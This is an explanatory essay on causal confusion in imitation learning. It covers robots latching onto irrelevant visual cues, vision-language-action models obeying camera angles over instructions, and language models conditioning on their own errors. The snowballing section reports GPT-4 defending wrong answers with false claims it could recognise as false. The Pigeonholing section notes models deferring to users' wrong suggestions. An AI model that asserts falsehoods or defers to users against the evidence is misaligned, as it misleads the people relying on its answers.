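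Chen and colleagues propose a version called Causal-ACT, which trains the network with random subsets of its image features switched off. They then run the trained robot to find which subset earns the most reward. Causal-ACT completed 96% of transfers in the training scene and 82% with the extra cubes gone.

Varying the training scenes also helped plain ACT, but only when the variation came close to the test. Success was 91% when the scenes had one to six extra cubes, with each number equally likely. It was 34% when the colours and positions varied but the number of cubes was weighted as heavily as possible towards six. These figures are averages over three training runs of 50 trials each. Chen and colleagues do not report the runs separately, so readers can't tell whether success dropped to 23% in every run or fell much further in some than in others.

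### Robots that follow the scene and ignore the instruction

Newer robots often run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Engineers build them on models pretrained on large collections of images and text, hoping the robot will inherit an understanding of both. The models can still pick up irrelevant cues. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) lists camera viewpoint, background and lighting among them. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) notes that robotics has only recently begun to study such shortcuts, long after computer vision did.

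Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several of these models on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. Either the instruction or the angle was enough to identify the task. The researchers then swapped the angles, so the image matched one task and the instruction named the other. They trained each model three times and ran 40 trials for every pairing of task and angle.

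Three of the models, π0, π0.5 and MiniVLA, followed the camera angle in 99% to 100% of the swapped trials and almost never completed the task in the instruction. On the original pairings, they had succeeded in 50% to 70% of trials. In nearly every swapped trial, across all three training runs, they reached for the wrong bowl, the one paired with that camera angle during training, rather than halting or moving wildly.

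Other models were less consistent. A small model called SmolVLA never followed the misleading angle, yet it completed only 10% of the swapped trials, down from 62% on the original pairings. An observer who knew about the cue would have had reason to expect trouble from SmolVLA, but could not have predicted from the cue what the robot would do. When the researchers trained a variant of SmolVLA whose movement-producing part had no earlier training, it followed the angle in 17% of trials on average. The standard deviation across the three runs was 28 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to any one run.

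In a second simulator, the cue was the background colour, which may have been a stronger signal. The same variant followed the cue in every swapped trial, in all three runs. The failure seems to become uniform when the cue is strong enough, and to vary more with the random seed when it is weaker.

Gerigk and colleagues repeated the test with a physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, the purple cup and a blue towel in the background always went with the left side, and the green cup on a bare table went with the right. SmolVLA and a version built on an older vision-language model both succeeded in every trial with these familiar combinations. When the researchers swapped the cues, SmolVLA succeeded in 47.5% of trials, while the older version succeeded in none, always choosing the side that the cues indicated. This difference did not show in their scores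 on the familiar combinations. Its exact size may be partly luck, because the study trained only one of each model for this test.

The pretrained models' general ability did not predict how the robots behaved either. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average score on standard image-and-text benchmarks, but the robot built on it rarely succeeded and often followed the cue.

The researchers' remedy was to make the visual cue less dependable during training so that the model would rely more on the instruction. Its success also depended on the seed. For π0.5, it worked in two training runs, but the robot from the third still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time.

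### What a tester could have foreseen

Some planted cues take more testing to expose than others. A digit that shows the agent's last action becomes misleading as soon as the agent acts for itself, so a trial run in the ordinary environment reveals the problem, though testing on held-out recordings does not. The irrelevant cubes and camera angles do not depend on the robot's actions, so the correlation persists in a trial run and breaks only when somebody changes the scene. Strictly speaking, these are cases of distribution shift imposed from outside, although Chen and colleagues call their case causal confusion. The 89% success rate with the cubes and the two perfect scores with the cups all came from live trials, so watching the robot work would have revealed little.

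De Haan and colleagues tried two statistical analyses of the recordings from MountainCar, and neither separated the real causes of the expert's actions from the misleading input. The first measured how much information each input carried about the expert's next action. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the misleading input carried 0.654, more than one of the causes. The second was a standard test for causation, which checks whether an input still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. All three figures dropped below 0.03 bits, so by this test none of the inputs was a cause. The test fails because the car's current state follows almost entirely from its previous state and action, so the current state adds almost no information. De Haan and colleagues conclude that someone has to intervene, either by running the agent or by asking the expert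 what to do in new situations.

Forecasts can be very good when the tester already suspects a particular cue. Gerigk and colleagues devised a measure called the action margin. They show a model a picture from one of two tasks with the instruction for the other, and compare its internal state with its usual state in each task. If the state is closer to that of the task in the picture, the robot will probably follow the picture. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, the measure's ranking was close to the ranking by actual behaviour (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). The test can be run without a robot, but someone has to think of pairing the wrong picture with the instruction.

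Nobody planted the cue behind the inertia problem or had to guess it in advance. Codevilla and colleagues tested their models in more than 80 hours of simulated driving, where a car that stays stopped at a green light is easy to notice. A cue that misleads the agent only in rare situations could go unnoticed for far longer.

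## Do language-model agents mistake their own outputs for evidence?

An engineer can cover the dashboard lamp that misleads a driving network, but a language model's last action is harder to remove from its input, because the model predicts each word from text that includes the words it has already written. If language models have auto-suggestive delusions, in which they mistake their own outputs for evidence, the delusions would arise because those outputs become part of their input.

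Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Suppose it had five candidates and rated them equally likely. The people who wrote its training text had usually seen the title page before they named an author. Say they named the right one 96% of the time and each of the other four 1% of the time. A model that reads its own guess as the work of such a writer will calculate

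P(Maxwell is the author | the text names Maxwell) = (0.2 × 0.96) / (0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.96.

The correct figure is still 0.2, because the model picked the name at random. A model that uses 0.96 instead may then describe Maxwell's university and earlier papers, and an agent with an email account may email Maxwell to ask for the data. Douglas and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. Their experiments used small networks trained on simple games.

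We would learn little from seeing "Maxwell" again in the next paragraph. Writers who have named an author rarely switch to another, so a good text predictor will repeat the name whether or not it now treats Maxwell as the likely author.

### Errors that snowball

Early evidence came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) The researchers put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both models gave their answer in the first word more than 95% of the time and justified it afterwards. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is 9,685. GPT-4 answered no when it was asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9,677. Across all the questions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications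 when it was asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

So the models did not simply lack the knowledge. Delusion is one possible explanation. A person who writes "no" has usually worked out the answer first without writing down the steps, and the model may treat its own "no" as if it had done the same. But any defence of a wrong answer has to contain something false, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that has become convinced of its "no" from one that is writing the kind of sentence that usually follows "no".

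Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed every error on the senator questions and left error rates of at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. When a model still answered wrongly, its reasoning nearly always contained a false claim that it could identify as false when the claim was presented separately.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same pattern in long factual answers from Qwen3, a family of open models. Claims were more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The larger model still made fewer errors in both cases. After a supported claim, its error rate was 29%, against 74% for the smallest model. After an unsupported claim, the rates were about 50% and 80%.

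Errors can also cluster because a model knows little about a topic, without one error causing the next. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by looking at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained.

The models also seemed more confident after a first fabrication. Their uncertainty about the next word halved within one token, while the disagreement between their predictions and a larger model's took three to five tokens to halve. A deluded agent would regain confidence this way, but any model might also do so once it had produced the hard word in a sentence and only had to finish it. Chakrabarti used an AI system with web search to judge the claims and had not yet checked a sample by hand.

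### A running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's history. To study how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one, the researchers supplied the plan and all the facts. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57.

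Nearly every model got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven in the main comparison, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Long runs are hard even at a constant error rate, since an agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 has only an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. These models also became less accurate on individual turns as the runs went on.

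Either the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's side of the conversation. In one version every earlier total was correct, and in the others a chosen share were wrong. They then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100 in each version. Since the conversations were equally long, any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

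The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, which Sinha and colleagues call the self-conditioning effect. Length alone also reduced the smaller models' accuracy, which was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history contained no errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still became less accurate when the history contained errors.

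Reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. When Qwen3 ran in thinking mode, in which it writes out private working before it answers, its accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, may have weakened its tendency to continue whatever text it is given. Or thinking mode may have protected it by dropping the working from earlier turns, since the new working did not refer back to earlier answers.

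Even when Gemma3 models reasoned step by step as instructed, they became less accurate as errors accumulated in the history. This result is less certain, because the researchers had to write artificial working for the earlier turns and found it hard to make the planted errors realistic. If the earlier turns showed no working, the models soon followed that pattern and stopped writing any, even though the instructions asked for it.

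When Sinha and colleagues limited a Gemma3 model's context to its most recent turns, the model stayed accurate for longer, and shorter windows worked better. The fix suits this task because the model needs only the latest total from its past turns, but an agent repairing a large program needs much more of its history.

Asking models to recheck their totals every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks used up the space available for text and its accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 in thinking mode gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

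Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs on more realistic agent tasks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. These figures are rough because an agent that keeps repeating a failed search may be copying its earlier mistake or may be unable to come up with anything better.

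### Wrong about the world or wrong about the writer

In a delusion, the model infers something false about the world, such as who wrote a paper. Sinha and colleagues suggest that their models drifted towards "a personality that makes errors", which would mean that each model inferred something about the writer of the text it was continuing.

Suppose 95% of the people whose sums appear in the training text are careful and get 1% of them wrong, while the other 5% are careless and get 30% wrong. A predictor that knows nothing about the writer expects an error rate of

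0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0245.

After it sees one wrong total, the probability that the writer is careless rises to

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.61,

and the expected error rate rises to about 0.19. If the predictor then writes the next total itself, in the style it expects, it will make nearly eight times as many mistakes as before. Its first slip may have been a fluke, but the conclusion it draws from the slip makes itself true.

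In both accounts, the model treats its own output as evidence about something hidden. The second resembles predictor-policy incoherence, where the missing variable is the player's identity. But the two accounts predict different behaviour. A deluded model would be confident in its false guess and work competently from it. Its later claims would fit the guess, and its answers to unrelated questions would be as good as ever. A model that continues as a careless writer would get unrelated things wrong too. Telling the model that its guess was false should end a delusion, but would not improve its estimate of the writer.

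The running-total experiment fits the careless writer better. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a model could trust a false total completely without losing accuracy. But the planted errors made the models worse at looking up and adding the next number, which does not depend on whether the earlier totals were true.

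### Drafts marked as wrong

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether models recover once they know about an error. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and asked them to check these drafts and write a new solution. One wrong draft cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 52% to 17.5% on ten competition maths problems. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on a similar set of 13. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% on a third set with or without the draft. The maths sets were small, so the changes in the strongest models may be partly due to chance, but the weaker models also did much worse on larger sets of other problems.

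In another test, the prompt stated that the draft was wrong and warned against copying it. Accuracy still fell substantially on most of the benchmarks, so misplaced trust in the draft can't explain the drop by itself.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain the results either, because the models seem to have reused the structure of the wrong drafts they were shown. In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree, so Cheng and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn one attempt into another. Attempts the models made after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than attempts they made from scratch were, even when the prompt had labelled the draft as wrong. If the models had merely become careless, we wouldn't expect their errors to resemble the draft's.

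The drafts came from a few strong open models, so a model was often reading another model's mistakes rather than its own. Even so, the results limit what we can conclude from Qwen3's success with the running total. A reasoning model may be unaffected by a hundred wrong totals in easy sums and still follow one plausible but wrong argument about a hard problem.

When they correctly judged the draft to be wrong, Nvidia's Nemotron models got back towards their normal accuracy and sometimes exceeded it, while GPT-OSS-20B stayed well below its own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, likewise found that models often repeated a mistake they had just caught. They had trained these models to correct artificial errors, but the skill carried over poorly to errors the models made themselves. This difference between artificial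 errors and a model's own may affect any experiment that plants errors, including the one with the running total.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a wrong answer either in the user's message, as a suggestion, or in an earlier reply from the assistant. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse in maths and 40% worse in coding with mistakes in the context. The version with the assistant's reply bears more directly on delusion, because a user might really know the answer and a model may defer to the user out of learned politeness. When shown a correct solution to a coding problem that had several, the models also tended to repeat its approach and explore fewer alternatives. That solution gave them no false claim to believe and no careless writer to imitate, so some of the effect is probably plain repetition.

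Planted errors often do no harm. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a test using questions a model had already answered correctly with written reasoning. The researchers introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In 45% of cases the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and in 27% it corrected the error openly. The remaining 28% ended in a wrong answer, although a simpler way of classifying the outcomes had put that share at 43%. The model could already solve these questions, so it had little need to rely on the altered step, whereas someone who has to guess an author's name has nothing else to rely on.

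### Before and after further training

Most of these experiments used models that had already had further training after pretraining. To test whether copying human text causes the problem, it would help to see how the same models behaved before that training. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, made this comparison for three pairs of models, as part of a study of 22.

Armstrong asked each model two questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong inserted "yes" or "no" as the model's first answer and measured how this changed the second. The inserted word is an intervention, so it carries no information about chess. Yet it shifted the second answers in all the models, including the three that were only pretrained.

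Further training changed how the models used the inserted answer. Armstrong located a pattern of internal activity that carried the first answer and strengthened it. This pushed the second answer in the opposite direction for 0% to 21% of questions in the models with pretraining only, and for 14% to 49% in their further-trained versions. The further-trained models had not learned to disregard words they hadn't chosen, and someone who had studied only the pretrained versions would have misjudged the direction of the effect more often.

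These were mostly matters of opinion, and the main version of the prompt had the model answer as a member of the public taking a survey. A person who calls chess a sport probably holds other views consistent with that, so consistency is part of playing the role well. The shift shows that models draw conclusions from answers they did not choose, but not that they come to believe falsehoods.

### What would show a missing confounder

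Together, the results from planted errors fit the idea that the model is continuing a flawed text better than the idea that it wrongly trusts a guess. But none of these experiments was designed to separate the two. An experiment could do so by planting a single false claim, then measuring how likely the model considers the claim and how often it errs on unrelated questions. A deluded model should consider the claim more likely without making more errors on unrelated questions, while a model imitating a careless writer should make more of those errors.

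Even clear delusion-like behaviour in a language model would not by itself prove that a confounder is missing. A model can repeat an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge, because the conversation is long, or because it tends to copy whatever it has just read. In the running-total task, the prompt contains every number the model needs, so a missing fact about the sums can't explain a repeated error.

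Researchers could test for such a delusion by training two small models on separate sets of invented documents. Each document would name a paper's author near the beginning and reveal the true author at the end. The writers of the first set would have seen the paper's title page, while the writers of the second would have guessed, but neither model would see a title page. If missing information causes the delusion, only the model trained on the first set should become more confident that Maxwell is the author after writing his name.

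## Do more data and larger models remove the confusion?

More documents from writers who had seen the title page would not help a model that never sees one. But developers of large models train on text from many places and many kinds of writer, and they might hope that this variety exposes correlations that hold only for some places or writers.

The argument that variety is not enough comes from the online post that introduced the shorts and ice cream example. *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* quotes this argument to dispute it. The argument concerns concept shift, which *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) defines as a change, between training and use, in how the inputs relate to the answer the model has to predict. A hidden factor can cause such a shift just by being more common in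 one place than in another.

### Two climates

The original diary came from a region where half the days are sunny. Suppose someone with the same habits lives where only 10% of days are sunny. This person wears shorts on 18% of days (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), and half of those days are sunny (0.09 / 0.18). So

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

If the seller imposes the shorts every morning, the chance is

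P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17.

Now train one model on equal numbers of days from both diaries, without saying which days came from where. The first diary has shorts on half its days and the second on 18%, so the model learns

P(ice cream | shorts) = (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.18 × 0.45) / (0.5 + 0.18) = 0.66.

| Chance of ice cream | Half of days sunny | 10% of days sunny | Both diaries pooled |
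|---|---|---|---|
| When the person chose the shorts | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| When the seller imposed them | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The pooled prediction is too low for the first region and too high for the second, although the training data included both. Training on a thousand times as many days would only make the estimate of 0.66 more precise. Adding a third region would change the average but wouldn't make it right for every region.

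The original post used different figures: someone in shorts has a 90% chance of eating ice cream on a sunny day and a 25% chance on other days. The right prediction could then be anything between 25% and 90%, depending on the climate. According to the post, this problem goes away if the model is used somewhere as sunny as the average training location, or if each diary is labeled with where it came from.

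More data and larger models correct the top row of the table but not the bottom row. A model trained only on the second diary correctly predicts 0.45 for a person who chose shorts, but a seller who hands out shorts because of that prediction will get 0.17. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* raises the same problem for language models. They learn to predict a fixed dataset from the internet, but to deal with users and the world they need to predict the consequences of their own actions.

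### What a large model could work out

A large model might not need the labels. If a diary mentions snow tyres and wet socks, the model can infer that it comes from the cloudier region and predict 0.45 instead of 0.66. Web pages contain many such clues, so this is a good reply to the objection about pooling. But identifying the region only tells the model how often the sun shines there, not whether it is out today. If the model treats its own choice of shorts as evidence that the sun is out, its forecast will be wrong in any region.

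The link between shorts and ice cream is stronger in one region's diary than in the other's, which suggests that something is hidden but doesn't show what it is. The diaries would look exactly the same if shorts made people want ice cream, and did so more strongly in the sunnier region. In that case, imposing shorts in the cloudier region would give 0.45.

*OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* offers a stronger reply, that a deep neural network can discover variables nobody recorded. It could infer that shorts, sunscreen and ice cream share an unseen cause. In the same exchange, a defender of the original argument answered that a model trained on a fixed dataset can infer a possible cause but can never confirm that it is the right one, at least without region labels or data from interventions.

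Sunscreen makes this dispute easy to check. Suppose people in the half-sunny region use sunscreen with the same probabilities as they wear shorts, 0.9 on sunny days and 0.1 on others. One explanation of the record is that hidden weather drives all three habits. It takes seven probabilities to write down: one for sun, and two for each habit. A rival explanation has no weather in it. Sunscreen makes people more likely to put on shorts, and sunscreen and shorts both tempt them to buy ice cream. This also takes seven probabilities (one for sunscreen, two for shorts, four for ice cream) and reproduces every frequency in the record. The two explanations disagree about the promotion. With hidden weather, imposing shorts gives 0.45, as before. Under the rival it would give

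0.5 × 0.79 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.62,

where 0.79 and 0.45 are the chances of ice cream for people in shorts with and without sunscreen. With three habits on record, then, the defender is right that the model can't tell.

With ten habits, though, the weather explanation needs only 21 probabilities, while a general web of habits influencing one another can need up to 1,023. A learner that favours short descriptions would therefore choose the weather. Another reply to the post relies on this idea, arguing that true causes compress data better than accidental patterns do, so larger models should learn the causes as they compress more. The argument is strong when the hidden factor leaves many traces, but it fails when the factor leaves no other trace, as with the boxes. There the record of choices and prizes fits the informed expert and the magician equally well, and neither explanation is shorter.

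Compressing the data better would not lead a model to stop using the correlation either. In the half-sunny region, a model needs an average of 0.99 bits to record whether the person bought ice cream on a given day if it ignores their clothes, and 0.75 bits if it uses them (one bit is the information in a fair coin toss). The best possible compressor would therefore still treat shorts as a sign of sun, which is a mistake only when the agent itself supplied the shorts.

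There is some evidence that predictors do better by keeping non-causal information. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) compares predictors given every available feature in tables of data with predictors given only the causal features. Those given every feature were more accurate, both in the setting that supplied the training data and in new settings. The paper notes that causal methods may do better on other datasets, and that its own data probably don't meet the assumptions under which theory favours them. Nobody acted on the features in these forecasting tasks, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when someone does. But they make it doubtful that pressure to predict well, even across varied settings, will by itself stop a model from using non-causal features.

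A language model can also learn about causes from text in which people describe them, a source the driving networks lacked. Its training text will have included the fact that people wear shorts and buy ice cream because it is hot, and if the seller asks whether free shorts will sell ice cream, it may well answer no. It is less certain whether the model uses that knowledge when it acts. GPT-4 wrote false claims about prime numbers even though it could reject most of them when asked about them separately.

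Text also contains records of interventions. The critic of the original argument cited Gregor Mendel, who inferred hidden factors of inheritance without observing them. The reply was that Mendel had to intervene to find them, which he did by deliberately crossing pea plants. But anyone who reads his results can learn from those crosses without repeating them.

### Learning from other people's experiments

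In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to experiment by imitating records of someone else's experiments. Each episode in their main test has five variables, A to E, with random causal links between them. For the first five steps, an expert sets each variable in turn to a high or low value and observes the others. The expert then receives a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and chooses the intervention that should work best given what it has found. The imitation learner trains only on these records.

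The researchers designed the training data so that D never influenced E, directly or through other variables, although the two could still be correlated because something else influenced both. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E. An agent that had only memorised the links in the training data would never have used D to raise E. The trained agents ran the experiments, detected the new link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Their choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, including two based purely on correlations.

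The agents needed to experiment at test time. They did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues removed the experiments from both training and testing, or let them only watch the variables, though watching was better than nothing. Variety in the training data also mattered, and the main version drew on 1,277 different patterns of links. With 428, the agents coped less well with the new link, and with 195 they did poorly and showed signs of memorising their training examples.

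Diverse data helped here, despite the argument about climates, because the expert in these records has no private information. It picks its first variable at random, works through the rest in order, and bases its final choice on results that the imitator can see. It would have run the same experiments whatever the links were, so its choice of experiments is no evidence about the links, and conditioning on that choice gives the same answer as treating the experiments as interventions. The imitator therefore loses nothing by taking the expert's place. The held-out link is a severe gap in what the records cover, but it doesn't involve an expert acting on information hidden from the imitator. Lampinen and colleagues say that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners, and they expect agents that also train through interaction to develop more robust strategies.

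In their harder tasks, agents needed explanations in words. In one task, an agent saw a room of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. Only one of these properties mattered in each episode, and the agent earned a reward for picking the object that was the odd one out in that property. The agent wasn't told which property it was, but could use a magic wand to change an object and test a guess. Agents learned the task much better when training also required them to predict a written explanation of each result.

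Explanations could even resolve a completely ambiguous record. In another version, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so nothing in the expert's behaviour showed which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when each feature singled out a different object, and agents given explanations about texture chose by texture. Because the agents followed whichever explanation they had been given, this remedy depends on the quality of the explanations.

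Lampinen and colleagues also tried a text version on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model with no training after pretraining. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever mattered. When the third feature mattered in a new problem, Chinchilla could discover this by experimenting, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. It had considerable help, since the researchers picked the best of ten prompts for each condition and the model chose its actions from a short list. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, Chinchilla did drastically worse with texture as the new feature, because no example then showed anyone testing texture.

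An agent with this skill could find the error behind the ice-cream promotion. If it gave the person shorts on 30 mornings in the half-sunny region, the diary's figure would lead it to expect about 22 ice creams, but it would see only 13 or 14. This weakens the claim that more text cannot raise the competence cap, because text that omits the hidden variable may still teach the agent how to find out what its actions do. However, the agent must be able to experiment and survive the results, and Lampinen and colleagues showed this kind of learning only for small sets of variables with few possible experiments.

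### Eight thousand hours of video games

Yue, Salia and colleagues varied data and model size directly in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026). They collected more than 8,300 hours of people playing over 40 games, from *Doom* to *Euro Truck Simulator 2*, and trained imitation learners with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The models receive an image of the screen 20 times a second and predict key presses and mouse movements.

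They also see the player's previous actions, the input that led earlier imitators to simply copy the previous action. Yue and colleagues kept it because it made the play more human, with keys held down for a natural length of time. They report pronounced causal confusion in early versions trained on little data, and in versions without a separate network for turning each prediction into key presses.

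To study the effect of depth (how many layers a network has), they first built a toy version of the dashboard lamp. A network sees whether there is an obstacle ahead, whether the brake light is on from the previous moment, and three inputs of pure noise. The expert brakes whenever there is an obstacle. Obstacles last for several moments, so the brake light is usually on when the expert is braking. The score for a trained network is

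log P(brake | obstacle, no light) − log P(brake | light, no obstacle).

A score of zero means the network brakes as readily for the light as for the obstacle, and a perfect network would have an infinite score. Every network with at least one non-linear layer eventually learned an approximately correct rule, and deeper networks learned it faster. A purely linear network made no progress, even though it could represent the correct rule.

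In real games nobody can list the true causes of a key press, so Yue and colleagues instead measured how much a model's predictions changed when they replaced some of the frames in a recording with frames from another scene in the same game. They left the record of past actions alone. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If a model only repeats its last action, its predictions would hardly change.

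The score generally rose with model size and with the amount of data, which ranged from about 30 million to 500 million frames. On the smallest dataset, however, larger models did not reliably score higher. The largest model also played best overall. In a simple shooting game, it landed 37 more hits than it took, compared with 24 for the smallest model.

The effect of depth is harder to assess at this scale because larger models are not always deeper. The 600-million-parameter model has nine layers, while the 150-million one has ten. The score also kept rising after models had begun to overfit and predict new recordings less well. Yue and colleagues conclude that reliance on the images and the ability to generalise do not always go together.

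More fundamentally, a high score shows that the model uses the picture, but not that it uses the right part of it. The robot that needed six irrelevant cubes in view was relying on its camera, and so were the robots that followed the camera angle and ignored the instruction, so all of them could have scored well on this test.

Human corrections also contributed, alongside scale. The researchers had a person watch a trained model play and take over whenever it got stuck. These corrections make up less than 1% of the recordings, but they show what to do in situations that the agent produced, which ordinary demonstrations seldom do. The study therefore can't show how well passive recordings alone would have worked.

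### What the recordings left out

The network in the toy problem receives both the obstacle and the light as input, and the game models receive both the screen and the past actions. Yue and colleagues therefore reduced confusion caused by a misleading visible input, and they rightly claim an improvement only for "some types of causal reasoning".

Scale should help with this type of confusion. The light is an imperfect guide to braking because it is off when an obstacle first appears and still on just after the obstacle has gone. The record includes a few of these moments, and a network that brakes for obstacles predicts them better than one that brakes for the light. Training to reduce prediction error therefore also pushes the network towards the true cause, if the record has enough of them. The extra hours of driving that worsened results for Codevilla and colleagues may have had too few.

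When the cause is hidden, the same pressure pushes the model toward the wrong rule. No rule based on clothes predicts the half-sunny diary better than 0.73 and 0.17, so a larger model with more pages will arrive at those figures. More data can even do harm. In the game with two levers, an imitator could recover from a bad start if the expert chose correctly less than 80% of the time. If the expert is always right but a poorly trained imitator puts the rate at 70%, the imitator will eventually abandon a lever that gives no reward. Once more training has made its estimate accurate, it will pull that lever forever.

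In the game study, Yue and colleagues fitted a curve to the largest model's error on new recordings as the data grew. The error fell steadily towards a floor of 1.111, where 1 would mean predicting every key press with certainty. Some of the remaining uncertainty is presumably chance, and a larger model might remove some of the rest. Some could also come from the player's plan, which the recordings leave out because it never appears on the screen.

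In one maze in *Quake*, a player has to press three red buttons to open a door. Without instructions, none of the four models pressed all three. Yue and colleagues attribute this to imitation, since walking past a button looks much like ordinary play. Adding the instruction "press the red button" made success much more common. It gave the models information that was missing from the images, without any additional hours of play.

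## Can interaction after pretraining repair the confusion?

The instruction to press the red button worked because somebody knew what the *Quake* recordings had left out. Nobody has a list of everything missing from a large model's training text. Developers can instead use on-policy training, in which they let the model act and train it further on what follows. The new information may come from an expert who comments on the model's actions, from the results of those actions, or from a reward.

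### Calling the expert back

The best-known procedure of this kind for imitation learners is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. An expert first demonstrates the task, and a learner trains on the recordings. The learner then attempts the task, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached. Engineers add these answers to the earlier recordings, train a new learner on all the data, and repeat the cycle. The expert can also make some of the moves in early rounds, so that a poor learner does not spend all its time in situations that a better one would avoid.

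Ross and colleagues tried this in *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The plain imitator kept falling off, and more laps from the human driver did not help because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the learner almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings contained no examples of getting away from a wall. DAgger's learner also got stuck at first, but the expert then showed it what to do in those situations. Its best version travelled about 3,030 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250.

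In another of their tests, the learner read its own output, as a language model does. It had to recognise handwritten words letter by letter, using the letter it had just predicted as a clue to the next. Without that clue it got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter as the clue raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which used the learner's own guesses as the clue during training, raised it to 85.5%.

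DAgger also guarantees a limit on how much worse the learner can do than the expert. If the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of decisions in the situations the learner reaches, and a single mistake adds at most u to the task loss when the expert takes over afterwards, then the learner's extra loss over T decisions is at most uTε. For a learner that errs once in a thousand decisions on a 100-step task, with u = 2, this limit is 0.2, compared with 10 for plain copying. But if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying. Mistakes in the game add little loss because it puts a fallen kart back on the track, but a real car that crashes can't carry on driving.

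The procedure requires an expert, such as a kart driver, who is available during training and can judge situations they would not have got into themselves. The millions of people who wrote a language model's training text cannot fill this role.

### An expert who knows where the prize is

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to stop errors from building up. Ortega and colleagues propose a similar exchange, which they call counterfactual teaching, to deal with hidden knowledge. In their training games, the expert knows the hidden variable. Before each move, the agent predicts what the expert would do and draws its own move from that prediction. The expert then reveals its choice, and the agent receives a larger penalty the less probability it gave that choice. The expert's choice only determines the penalty, and the game continues from the agent's move.

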